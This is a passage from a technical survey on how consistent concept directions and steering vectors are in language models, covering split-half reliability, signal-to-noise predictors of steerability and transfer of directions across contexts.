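$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \cos(u_k, \bar{u}_{-k}) \approx \frac{\sqrt{n-1}\;\bar{c}}{\sqrt{1 + (n-2)\,\bar{c}}}.$$

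For the split-half cosine, a researcher divides the pairs at random into halves $A$ and $B$ of $m = n/2$ pairs, averages each half, and compares the averages:

$$r_{1/2} = \cos(\bar{u}_A, \bar{u}_B) \approx \frac{m\,\bar{c}}{1 + (m-1)\,\bar{c}}.$$

Both approximations are exact if all pairs of differences have the same cosine. The table shows the formulas' results for several datasets. Its last column corrects the split-half cosine for the smaller size of the halves, as explained below.

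| Pairs | Mean pairwise cosine | Cosine to own average | Leave-one-out cosine | Split-half cosine | Split-half, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With 100 pairs and a pairwise cosine of 0.1, a typical difference vector is about 70 degrees away from the average direction. If the pairs are split into two halves of 50, the averages of the halves have a cosine of 0.85. The direction is therefore well estimated, even though individual pairs match it poorly. Reporting only the angle would make the concept look hopeless, while reporting only the cosine between halves would make it look more consistent than it is.

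A smaller dataset can also raise the cosine between a pair's difference and an average that includes that difference. If the differences have a pairwise cosine of 0.1, cutting the dataset from 1,000 pairs to 10 raises this score from 0.32 to 0.44, although the estimate of the direction gets much worse. Even unrelated differences have a cosine of 0.1 to their own average when there are 100 of them, and 0.32 when there are 10. Scores from datasets of different sizes are therefore comparable only if the tested pair is left out of the average.

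### Split-half reliability

The halves contain half as many pairs as the full dataset, so their agreement understates the reliability of the direction that a researcher will actually use. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, corrects for this:

$$r = \frac{2\,r_{1/2}}{1 + r_{1/2}}.$$

In the example, 0.85 becomes 0.92, the expected cosine between the direction from these 100 pairs and one from 100 new pairs of the same kind. Its expected cosine with the direction that unlimited pairs of the same kind would give is the square root of 0.92, or 0.96.

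The result from a single random split depends partly on chance. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the usual remedy in neuroscience, which is to apply the correction to many splits, average the results, set a negative average to zero, and then take the square root. With language models, both texts of a pair also belong in the same half, as do texts written from the same template. Otherwise the two halves share incidental features and agree because of those features rather than the concept.

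Reliability also sets the scale for comparing two different directions. If directions $A$ and $B$ have reliabilities $r_A$ and $r_B$ and independent errors, then

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_A\, r_B}.$$

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this relation for correlations between models' instability profiles, which record how much adding task-irrelevant context changes a model's results on each question. The relation also holds for cosines between directions. If each estimate has a reliability of 0.8, two estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of only about 0.8. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to two directions, one for a higher penalty on missed cases and one for a higher penalty on false alarms. It compares their cosine with the split-half cosine of each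 direction rather than with 1.

A direction can be highly reliable and still mix the concept with something else. If the positive text is longer in every pair, for example, the directions computed from both halves of the data will include text length.

### Separation along the direction

The scores so far concern differences between paired texts, but a monitor has to read one text at a time, with all its other properties still in place. The discriminability index $d'$ measures how well this works. It projects all activations onto the difference of means and divides the gap between the two groups' average readings, $m_+$ and $m_-$, by their typical spread:

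$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_+^2 + s_-^2\right)}},$$

where $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are the variances of the readings within each group. If the readings follow normal distributions with equal variance, a threshold halfway between the means classifies 69% of texts correctly at $d' = 1$, 84% at $d' = 2$ and 93% at $d' = 3$.

In the earlier example with sentiment and formality, pairs that switch only sentiment have a pairwise cosine of exactly 1 when there is no noise. Formality still moves each reading along $u$ up or down by 0.6, so $d'$ is $2/0.6 \approx 3.3$. Adding other concepts that overlap with $u$ would lower $d'$ but leave the pairwise cosine at 1.

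Conversely, a low pairwise cosine is no evidence that a probe will fail. Suppose a space has 4,096 dimensions, every coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the two groups' means are 30 apart. Most of the noise is perpendicular to the gap, so it reduces the mean cosine between individual pair differences to 0.1 but hardly affects a reading along the gap, where $d'$ is 30 and the groups don't overlap.

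Like the cosine between vectors and their own average, $d'$ is inflated when the same texts both define the direction and test it. With 100 texts per group in the same noisy space and no real difference between the groups, $d'$ along the estimated difference of means is about 9 on those texts and close to 0 on new ones. The inflation is usually smaller in real activations because they have fewer effective dimensions, but measuring it requires new texts.

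### What consistency predicts about steering

The main practical hope for these scores is that they predict whether a steering vector will work. Braun tests this with multiple-choice questions in which one answer matches a behaviour, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars after a week. For each question, Braun subtracts the other answer's logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) from the matching answer's logit. The measure of how well a vector works, called steerability, is the slope of the line that best fits the average difference plotted against the strength $\alpha$, for seven strengths from $-1.5$ to $1.5$. A slope of 2 means that adding the full steering vector multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 7.

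Braun computed steering vectors for 36 such behaviours at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs for each vector, and tested them on 500 other questions. Behaviours with a higher mean cosine between the pair differences and the steering vector were more steerable, as were those with a higher $d'$. Both rank correlations were statistically significant. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern, but the two works overlap, so they count as one piece of evidence.

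Steerability varied widely between behaviours. On the six most steerable datasets, the average shift in the logit difference was between 2.1 and 3.2, and between 9.5% and 22.5% of the questions moved the wrong way. On the six least steerable, about half did, as would happen with a useless vector. Braun also found that the average pair difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the pair differences in a dataset have similar lengths, this ratio is the inverse of their average cosine with the steering vector, which is their mean. The mean pairwise cosine is roughly the square of that average cosine, so it would be about 0.25 for the most steerable behaviours and below about 0.06 for the least.

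Part of this result may come from how the effect was measured. When pair differences point in different directions, they partly cancel and their average is shorter. Braun multiplied the unscaled average by $\alpha$, so the inconsistent behaviours received a weaker push at every strength, which flattens the slope. However, lower consistency also predicted that more questions would move the wrong way, which a shorter vector doesn't obviously explain. Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would show how much of the correlation remains.

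Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested more models and datasets. They used six models and 38 datasets, of which 26 concern personality and attitudes, 5 truthfulness and 7 safety. Half of each dataset supplied the steering vector and the scores, and the other half measured steerability, defined as in Braun's work. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

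$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-)},$$

where $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the two groups' covariances and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds up the variances of all coordinates. Unlike $d'$, the SNR counts noise in every direction. It's closely related to the pairwise cosine: if the two texts of a pair varied independently, $\bar{c}$ would be about $\text{SNR}/(1 + \text{SNR})$. This helps explain why the SNR and the mean cosine to the steering vector performed so similarly.

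| Pearson correlation with steerability | Qwen 3 14B | Qwen 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Mean cosine to steering vector | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

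Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are needed to separate the two groups. Intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions along which the pair differences vary locally. Neither measure did better than the simple scores overall.

Each data point in these correlations is one dataset at one layer, so each dataset contributes many related points, and the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent points would provide. The SNR still had a correlation of 0.74 with steerability across all models after Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the average effect of each layer, so the correlations don't seem to arise merely because middle layers are both well separated and easy to steer. The correlation was also 0.74 after they removed the average effect of each dataset. The SNR therefore seems useful both for choosing between datasets and for choosing a layer.

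Bhattarai and Alhanai argue that the SNR predicts steering success because steering works when the difference of means has found the right direction. They built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction. Each activation was a multiple of that direction plus a random selection of other features, and only the concept's multiple had a different distribution in the two groups. Across many such datasets, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and the true direction. It had a correlation of only $-0.33$ with the number of active features and none with how much the features overlapped.

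This explanation covers only random error, because the other features behaved the same way in both groups. A correlated concept can raise the SNR while making the direction worse. In the sentiment example with noise, making formality match sentiment in 75% of the texts raises the SNR from 1.5 to 3.5, but it also adds half a step of formality to the difference of means. A researcher who picked the dataset with the highest SNR would therefore pick the one contaminated by formality.

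In Braun's comparison of prompt formats, adding instructions that encourage or discourage the behaviour made the pair differences agree far better. When the prompts had instructions and no answer filled in, the direction from 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the direction from all the data. But these vectors steered no better than the ones from plain questions. One likely reason is that similar instructions appear in every pair, so part of the shared direction represents the instruction rather than the behaviour. However, the test questions used the plain format, which may have put the other vectors at a disadvantage.

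Other work also limits how far the scores can replace a steering test. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation, across 50 behaviours, between steering quality and the size of the gap between positive and negative activations. This is consistent with the SNR result, since a gap's size means little until it is divided by the spread, but it rules out the simplest diagnostic, which is the gap's size alone. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors from different question sets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 in Qwen-3.5 9B but had no effect on the model's behaviour.

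### Reliability and near neighbours in 1,036 concepts

The largest split-half test so far is in *From Stories to Features*, which has 1,000 stories for each side of its 1,036 concept pairs. At the layer that classified best in each of three models, the median cosine was 0.994 to 0.995 between directions computed from separate halves of the data (500 stories per side), and 0.988 to 0.990 between directions from quarters (250 per side). The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the half-data result from the quarter-data result almost exactly, which suggests that the remaining disagreement is ordinary sampling error.

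Classifying stories takes much less data than finding a stable direction. With only 8 stories per side, the vectors already separated new stories with a median AUC between 0.81 and 0.93, but two such vectors had a median cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUC was above 0.98 and the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. This again fits the formula, which predicts that 16 times as much data would raise 0.39 to 0.91 and 0.47 to 0.93. So when a probe trained on a small sample classifies well, that isn't evidence that a second sample would give a similar direction.

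The small samples drew positive and negative stories independently, while the halves and quarters kept the two stories from each premise together. The reported cosines imply a pairwise cosine of about 0.07 to 0.10 for independent draws and about 0.25 to 0.28 for matched stories, so roughly a quarter as many matched stories would give an equally stable direction. Matching removes the variation in premises from the error, although the formula for the difference of means stays the same.

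Some of the concepts are very close to each other, so a split-half cosine of 0.995 is not conclusive on its own. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference, and 0.850 with the one for care versus harm. The paper therefore compares each direction's estimated error with the distance to its nearest neighbour. It corrects the split-half cosine for the full number of stories and measures the cosine to the neighbour across different halves, so that errors shared through the same stories can't make two concepts look closer than they are. It then converts both cosines to sines of the corresponding angles. For every concept in all three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated error. The cosine of 0.943 between warmth and empathy corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees, while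 two estimates of a direction with typical reliability differ by about 4 degrees.

This shows that the 1,036 vectors aren't duplicates, but not that each one detects a separate concept. A text that moves an activation along the empathy direction also raises the reading along the warmth direction by 94% as much.

Some concepts needed many more stories than others before their directions converged. In every model, all the pairs about leadership styles were in the fastest third to converge, while all the pairs about honour and shame were in the slowest third. Truthfulness versus lying, egoism versus altruism, and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralisation, which safety researchers care about most, were among the slowest 5% in every model. Directions converged more slowly when the two sides had more similar vocabulary, as measured by word counts, with a rank correlation between 0.59 and 0.65.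 High consistency may therefore partly reflect differences in the words the two sides use.

To test how much a few distinctive words contribute to the directions, the paper replaced the 30 most distinctive English words on each side with neutral nouns for ten concepts and recomputed the directions. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the old ones, so those words can't be the main source. The cosine for "utilitarian push" was 0.78. The test doesn't show how much the rest of the vocabulary contributes.

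### What a low score can mean

Noise is the most harmless explanation for a low pairwise cosine. If the split-half cosine still rises towards 1 as the dataset grows, the pairs share a direction, and the large variation around it averages out. Some of this variation can be systematic. In Braun's questions, the matching answer is sometimes "A" and sometimes "B", so each pair difference also includes a step between the letters, whose sign varies. Suppose the behaviour step has length 1 and the letter step is perpendicular to it with length 2. Two pairs with the same letter order then have a cosine of 1, two with opposite orders have $-0.6$, and the average over a large balanced dataset is 0.2. The letter steps cancel in the mean, which therefore still points along the behaviour step.

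A dataset can also mix several sub-concepts. If half of 100 toxic texts are insults and half are threats, and the two change the activation in perpendicular directions, the mean pairwise cosine is about 0.5, the cosine to the average is 0.71, and random halves agree at about 0.98, because each half contains both kinds. These values match the last row of the table, where all pairs share one noisy direction, so average scores can't distinguish the two cases. A histogram of the pairwise cosines can, because they are all 0 or 1 in the mixed dataset but cluster around 0.5 in the noisy one. A researcher who suspects a particular division can also compute separate directions for insults and threats and compare their cosine with the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.8 and an observed cosine of 0.4, the true cosine would be about 0.5. If the two directions were the same, noise alone would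 lower the observed cosine only to about 0.8.

In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) address unstable directions by replacing the single vector with a distribution. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird", they generated 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions. They then trained 1,000 logistic probes, each on a random sample of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative descriptions, and fitted a normal distribution to the probe vectors. They used new vectors drawn from near the centre of this distribution as concept directions. They report that, when steering models towards joyful film reviews, these vectors balanced effect and fluency better than a single probe or a difference of means.

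The spread of this distribution is a useful error bar, but it probably doesn't describe the concept's breadth. Every random sample of toxic texts would contain both insults and threats, so all 1,000 probes would scatter around the same mixture of the two. Larger samples would reduce the scatter, even though toxicity would still include both. Zhao and colleagues also assume that errors in different coordinates are independent, so the distribution can't represent a concept that varies along a line or plane that isn't aligned with the coordinate axes of activation space.

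The remaining possibility is that the concept isn't linear. If a model arranged the twelve months in a regular circle, the steps from each month to the next would add up to zero, so their mean pairwise cosine would be $-1/11$ and there would be no average direction to estimate, even though the arrangement is orderly.

One way to look for non-linear structure is to train a second, more flexible classifier. Agarwal (2026), in *POOLBENCH*, a benchmark of 17 concepts in ordinary passages of text, compares a linear probe with a small neural network on the same activations and computes

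$$\text{gap} = \text{AUC}_{\text{network}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{linear}}.$$

A concept counts as non-linear if the gap is 0.03 or more. By this rule, six concepts were non-linear in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B: legal formality, frustration, film-review sentiment, toxicity, deference and the density of negations. In Mistral-7B, film-review sentiment had a gap of 0.027, just small enough to count as linear. For five difficult concepts, including causation, contrast and hedging, the network did worse than the linear probe, by 0.008 to 0.18. Agarwal concludes that these activations contain too little information about the concept for either classifier, and that the network overfitted.

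The results need some caution because legal formality and the density of negations appear in both groups, which is impossible if a gap must be at least 0.03 to count as non-linear. That threshold is also barely larger than the uncertainty of the AUC in a single test fold, about ±0.028. Still, the comparison separates two problems that produce the same low score for a linear probe. More flexible methods might help with toxicity, where the information seems to be present in another form, but probably not with causation.

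Even a genuine gap between linear and nonlinear probes doesn't show that the concept lacks a consistent direction. Suppose the negative activations lie on the curve $y = x^2$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and each one's positive counterpart lies 0.5 directly above it. Every pair difference is then $(0, 0.5)$, so the pairwise cosine is 1 and adding this one vector turns every negative activation into its positive counterpart. But no straight line separates the two groups, while a curved boundary does. The gap depends on the shape of the boundary between the groups, which can be curved even when all the pair differences point the same way.

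*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey et al., 2026) compresses token activations with a non-linear method, looks for dense clusters and treats each cluster as a concept, without assuming that concepts are directions. In the median case, only 45% of the tokens belonged to any cluster. The concepts also come from the clustering rather than from a researcher's labels, so someone whose toxicity direction scored badly would first have to find out whether any cluster corresponds to toxicity.

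## Linear consistency across contexts

A researcher may fit a toxicity direction on forum comments and then use it to monitor emails, source code or the fiftieth turn of a conversation. High scores on the forum data don't show whether the direction will work in these other contexts. To find out, the researcher fits the direction in one context, $A$, and tests it in another, $B$. The test can use cosine similarity, classification accuracy or steering, and these often give different results.

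### Cosine, accuracy and steering effect

The test that needs the least computation finds a direction in each context and takes the cosine between them, ideally corrected for the reliability of both estimates. A held-out accuracy test projects texts from context $B$ onto the direction from context $A$ and counts how many are classified correctly. A steering test adds the vector from $A$ while the model processes texts from $B$ and measures the change in the model's output.

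Accuracy can be high even when the cosine is low. Let $v_A$ be the unit-length direction from $A$, and $\Delta_B$ the difference of means in $B$. The two groups' average readings in $B$ then differ by $\|\Delta_B\|\cos(v_A, \Delta_B)$. If $\Delta_B$ has length 30 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, a cosine of 0.1 still gives a $d'$ of 3, enough to classify 93% of texts correctly.

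A threshold can fail to transfer between contexts even when their toxicity directions are identical. If every email has a higher reading than every forum comment for reasons unrelated to toxicity, a threshold chosen on comments flags all emails. AUC on the emails doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on how the emails rank against each other. A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold should therefore be tested at that threshold.

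The effect of steering depends on how the rest of the model uses the activation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation. Adding a small vector $\alpha v$ to the activation then changes the output measure by about $\alpha\, g \cdot v$. If $g = (1, 1)$, steering with $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ has about the same effect, although the cosine between the two vectors is 0. Steering with a vector at right angles to $g$ has almost no effect, even if the vector classifies the concept well.

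### Fragmented directions in vision models

Sonthalia and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison across contexts, but it concerns vision models, so its numbers can't be carried over to language models. They call each type of image, such as dots or raised fingers, a regime. Within-regime direction consistency is the leave-one-out cosine. Cross-regime direction consistency takes the average direction $\hat{v}_A$ from regime $A$ and averages its cosine with each of the $n$ pair differences $\Delta_k$ in regime $B$:

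$$C_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \cos(\hat{v}_A, \Delta_k).$$

They then replace the test pairs with random pairs of images to get a chance baseline, and run a one-sided $t$-test for each combination of regimes. With $m$ regimes, a result counts as significant if its $p$-value is below $0.05/m^2$. The fragmentation score is the share of cross-regime tests that fail:

$$\mathrm{Frag} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } A \neq B \text{ with } p_{A \to B} \geq 0.05/m^2}{m(m-1)}.$$

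A score of 0 means that every regime's direction does better than chance in every other regime, and a score of 1 means that none does.

Across 46 vision models and ten concepts, 99.1% of within-regime tests were significant, but only 52.2% of cross-regime tests were. The cross-regime figure was 99.3% for dog to horse and 94.6% for young to old, compared with 46.9% for two to three and 18.3% for dry to wet. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that the concepts differ because wrinkles look similar on faces and hands, while a handwritten 3 and three raised fingers look little alike.

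A fragmentation score of 0 can occur even when directions agree only weakly. For the step from two to three, a model trained on labelled images had a score of 0.67, while CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, had a score of 0. But CLIP's cross-regime cosines were only 0.08 to 0.29. Variation between individual images partly explains these low values, since CLIP's within-regime cosines were only 0.51 to 0.74. Dividing each cross-regime cosine by the within-regime cosine of the tested regime removes most of that variation and approximates the cosine between the two average directions. The result for CLIP is about 0.4 for dots and spheres and 0.15 for dots and fingers. For SigLIP, a similar model, it is about 0.7 for dots and spheres. All of these pairs count as unfragmented. With more images, even weaker similarities would become significant and the score would fall further.

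For all ten concepts, models with higher within-regime scores also had higher cross-regime scores. This is encouraging for better models, but variation between images lowers both scores, which would produce some correlation on its own. Directions also classified images from other regimes more accurately in models with higher cross-regime scores. Sonthalia and colleagues first centred the readings using a few images from the new regime, so this result doesn't show that a fixed threshold would transfer.

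### Code correctness and facts in conversation

Language models have similar problems with more practical concepts. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) looks for a direction that separates correct programs from incorrect ones in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The test was to pick the correct program out of four candidates, so chance is 25%. The table gives the accuracy of difference-of-means directions on two sets of programming tasks, averaged over the models, prompts and ways of reading the activations.

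| Source of the direction | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| MBPP+, another benchmark | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Same benchmark, one fault per pair | 19.6% | 47.6% |

The setup that worked best within BigCodeBench, a plain prompt with activations averaged over the program's tokens, didn't transfer any better. It scored between 71% and 77% in all four models with directions from BigCodeBench itself, but between 16% and 28% with directions from the model-written tasks.

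The last row of the table is the most surprising. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a single fault into each of a set of correct programs, such as replacing "==" with "!=", and kept the versions that failed their tests. Each correct program and its faulty version form a close to ideal contrastive pair, because almost nothing changes except correctness. The direction had an accuracy of 83.3% on new pairs of this kind from BigCodeBench, but it did worse than chance on the benchmark's ordinary candidates.

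Part of the failure came from the choice of layer. Choosing the layer with ordinary candidates instead of single-fault pairs raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%. But at the best layer, the single-fault direction still reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for the direction from ordinary candidates. Adding rewritten versions of the faulty programs, with different variable names and structure, didn't help.

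Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different task from judging independent attempts. Alternatively, the ordinary direction may look better than it is. Its training pairs combine the benchmark's reference solution with a language model's failed attempt, so the direction may partly detect who wrote the code. The single-fault pairs remove that clue. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, "the correctness direction" depends heavily on which incorrect programs the researcher chose.

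Context can also change within one conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that statements a model represents as factual at the start can be represented as non-factual a few turns later, and vice versa. A truth monitor's readings then become systematically wrong, which is worse than a loss of accuracy.

Such a reversal has at least two possible explanations. The direction may keep its meaning while the model's representation of the statement changes, for example because a user has persuaded the model to play a flat-earther. Or the direction itself may have reversed, so that true statements now lie at the other end. Testing unrelated facts can help distinguish these explanations. If "Paris is in France" still reads as true late in the conversation while "the Earth is round" reads as false, the direction has probably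 kept its meaning. If both now read as false, either the direction has reversed or the conversation has changed how the model treats facts in general.

### Steering across cues and datasets

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* used steering to test whether directions transfer across contexts. Three models answered multiple-choice questions that included a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, a hint for passing the grader or an insider tip. The steering vectors were meant to make the model mention the cue in its written reasoning. The measured effect is the share of responses that gained a mention minus the share that lost one.

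Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B. With the professor cue, the effect was $+0.26$ on MMLU (a broad exam), $+0.10$ on BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and $+0.06$ on GPQA (difficult science questions). Vectors from one cue or dataset generally worked about as well in another setting as that setting's own vector. Across datasets, the effect of a transferred vector correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the test setting's own vector, and at only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect in the setting it came from. Across cues, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11.

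The high correlations are inflated because both effects were measured on the same questions. Measuring each effect on a separate half of the questions lowered the correlations to 0.75 for datasets and 0.41 for cues. After a correction for the noise in the smaller samples, both were consistent with 1, although the estimate for cues was imprecise.

The vectors could be very different. The BBH vector also worked on MMLU, despite a cosine of only 0.04 with the MMLU vector. However, the BBH vector acted at layer 3 and the MMLU vector at layer 10, and the layers in between could turn the BBH vector into something like the MMLU vector. The paper also compared vectors at the same layer. Vectors found by optimising the model's responses were almost at right angles to the difference of means, and the paper describes their effects as comparable. But the cosines come from GPQA with the professor cue,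 where the difference of means had an effect of $+0.06 \pm 0.09$ in Gemma-3 12B, and two vectors can easily have similar effects if both effects are small.

If the setting matters so much more than the vector, perhaps adding any vector of the same length would make the model mention the cue. Random vectors would test this, but the listed experiments don't include them. On MMLU, 29% of responses gained a mention and only 3% lost one, so any vector would need to have a similarly one-sided effect. This makes pure disruption a less likely explanation, but a random control would be more convincing.

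Classification accuracy did not predict the steering effect either. Among the four cues on GPQA, the cue whose mentions were easiest to detect in Gemma-3 12B had an effect of only $+0.01$, while the insider tip had an effect of $+0.18$. However, the AUCs ranged only from 0.61 to 0.66, so any correlation would be hard to detect. The layers also differed between settings, which makes all of these comparisons harder to interpret.

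### The best direction to push in each context

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, approached the question from the model's output. They represent a concept by a list of words and measure how strongly the model expresses it by the total probability of those words as the next token. Let $r$ be a vector with a 1 for every word on the list and a 0 for every other word, and let $p$ contain the model's current probabilities. A small push $v$ at activation $h$ changes the concept's probability by approximately

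$$g_h \cdot v, \qquad g_h = J_h^\top F_p\, r.$$

The matrix $J_h$ describes how the logits respond to changes in the activation, and $F_p = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ converts changes in logits into changes in probability. Both depend on the context, so the best direction to push the activation can also change with the context.

To find that direction, Shafran and Geva compute

$$v^*(h) \propto (G_h + \lambda I)^{-1} g_h, \qquad G_h = J_h^\top F_p\, J_h.$$

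The quantity $v^\top G_h v$ measures how much a push changes the logits overall, with more weight on likely words. When $\lambda$ is small, $v^*$ is the direction whose effects on the logits correlate best with the word list. This correlation, called alignment, measures how well the push targets the concept. The plain gradient $g_h$ is instead the direction that most increases the concept's probability for a push of fixed length.

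They computed $v^*$ in eight neutral contexts for each of 50 concepts, in four language models. In early layers, the directions for the same concept in different contexts were almost at right angles. They became more similar in later layers, but in most models their average cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. A direction from another context reached less than 10% of the local direction's alignment in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

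The effect of an ordinary steering vector can vary widely with where in a text it is applied. For the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a difference-of-means vector for "green" had an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" and only 0.14 at the last word. Steering at "green" raised the probability of "green" 3.2 times as much as steering at the last word, even though the output was more than three times as sensitive to pushes at the last word. In a larger test on 16,000 web texts, steering where alignment was low could make the concept's words less likely.

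However, some of the variation may come from how the concept is measured. After "She has complete", the most likely word for trust might be "confidence", while after "The mechanic was" it might be "honest". The gradient gives more weight to words that are already likely, so the best push differs between these contexts even if the model represents trust the same way in both. The inverse in $v^*$ may add more variation by boosting directions that hardly affect the output, much as it does in LDA. Comparing the gradients without the inverse would show how much variation it adds.

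A shared direction can also be useful when the local directions have low cosines with one another. If every pair of local directions has a cosine of 0.2, their average over many contexts has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ with each. A researcher would learn more about a fixed steering vector by testing this average in new contexts than by testing one context's best direction in another.

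### The argument for invariant directions

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the transformer's architecture forces concepts to have the same representation in every context. Parts of a transformer read the residual stream through matrices that are the same for every text. For example, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final activation into logits. They argue that a model can use a concept through such a matrix only if the concept appears in a form that the matrix can read in every context.

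Their theorem covers concepts for which a fixed vector $\phi$ satisfies

$$\phi^\top W_U\, h(c) = k(f(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c,$$

where $f(c)$ is the value of the concept and $k$ turns it into a number. Setting $w = W_U^\top \phi$ gives $w \cdot h(c) = k(f(c))$. Two contexts with the same concept value must then have the same reading along $w$, and their activations can differ only at right angles to it. So the relevant information lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context.

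The proof is valid, but the definition already contains most of the conclusion because it assumes that one linear reading of a concept works in every context. The theorem finds the direction of that reading, but doesn't show that truth or code correctness meets the assumption. A model could read a concept differently in different contexts, through its attention patterns or nonlinear layers. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not apply to features that work through nonlinear gating.

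They also claim that a word's activation gives the direction for its concept, so the activation of "France" should give the direction that represents France in "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They tested this on eight tasks: animals, countries, cartoon characters, authors, languages, emotions, fruits and companies. For each task, they took the activations of the class names, subtracted their average, and assigned each description to the class whose direction gave the largest projection. In LLaMA3-8B, accuracy ranged from 52% for emotions to 89% for languages, compared with 17% to 25% by chance.

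These results come from the best attention head for each task, out of about a thousand. With 300 descriptions and six classes, the best of a thousand heads performing at chance would score about 24%, compared with 17% for a single head on average, so luck can't explain the results in LLaMA3-8B. But GPT-2 Small, which has the same kinds of fixed matrices, scored only 17.4% on emotions, where chance is 16.7%. Ranking the emotion names by the model's output probabilities gave 49.8%. The model had usable information about emotions, but the activations of the emotion names didn't provide directions for reading it, so the architecture alone evidently doesn't guarantee that they will.

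### Why both sides can be right

The two sides mostly measure different things. In model B from the introduction, the sentiment steps for restaurant and film reviews, $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, are at right angles, so the sentiment direction is fragmented. But the reading direction $(1, 0, 1)$ works perfectly for both kinds of review. It satisfies the condition in the theorem even though the concept has no consistent step.

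A single reading direction $w$ can work for many contexts at once. It has to satisfy $w \cdot \Delta_c = 1$ for the average step $\Delta_c$ in every context $c$, and a solution exists whenever the steps are linearly independent, which they nearly always are with four contexts and thousands of dimensions. However, the shared reading is noisier. If $m$ contexts have steps of equal length at right angles to each other, and the noise is equal in all directions, the shared reading has a $d'$ that is $\sqrt{m}$ times smaller than a separate reading for each context. It also might not work in a context that wasn't used to find it.

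The code results show that a direction fitted on one source often fails on another, which doesn't rule out the existence of a correctness direction. A better test of the invariance claim would fit one direction on several sources together and test it on a source left out of the fit.

A direction that gives accurate readings of a concept in every context can still be a poor choice for steering. Suppose a model stores sentiment twice, so that the activation is $(s, s)$, and later layers use the first copy for restaurant reviews and the second for film reviews. Reading along $(1, 0)$ gives the right sentiment for both. Pushing along $(1, 0)$ has full effect on restaurant reviews but none on film reviews, where the best push is along $(0, 1)$. A push of the same length along $(1, 1)$ has 71% of the maximum effect on both. So a fixed steering vector can work reasonably well even when the best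 directions for each context are at right angles.

The difference between contexts should shrink towards the end of the model. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix maps a given push to the same change in the logits in every context, apart from the effect of a normalisation step. A push at an earlier layer also passes through attention and nonlinear layers, whose response depends on the text. This fits Shafran and Geva's finding that the best local directions become more similar with depth. Even at the last layer, though, the best push depends on which words are likely.

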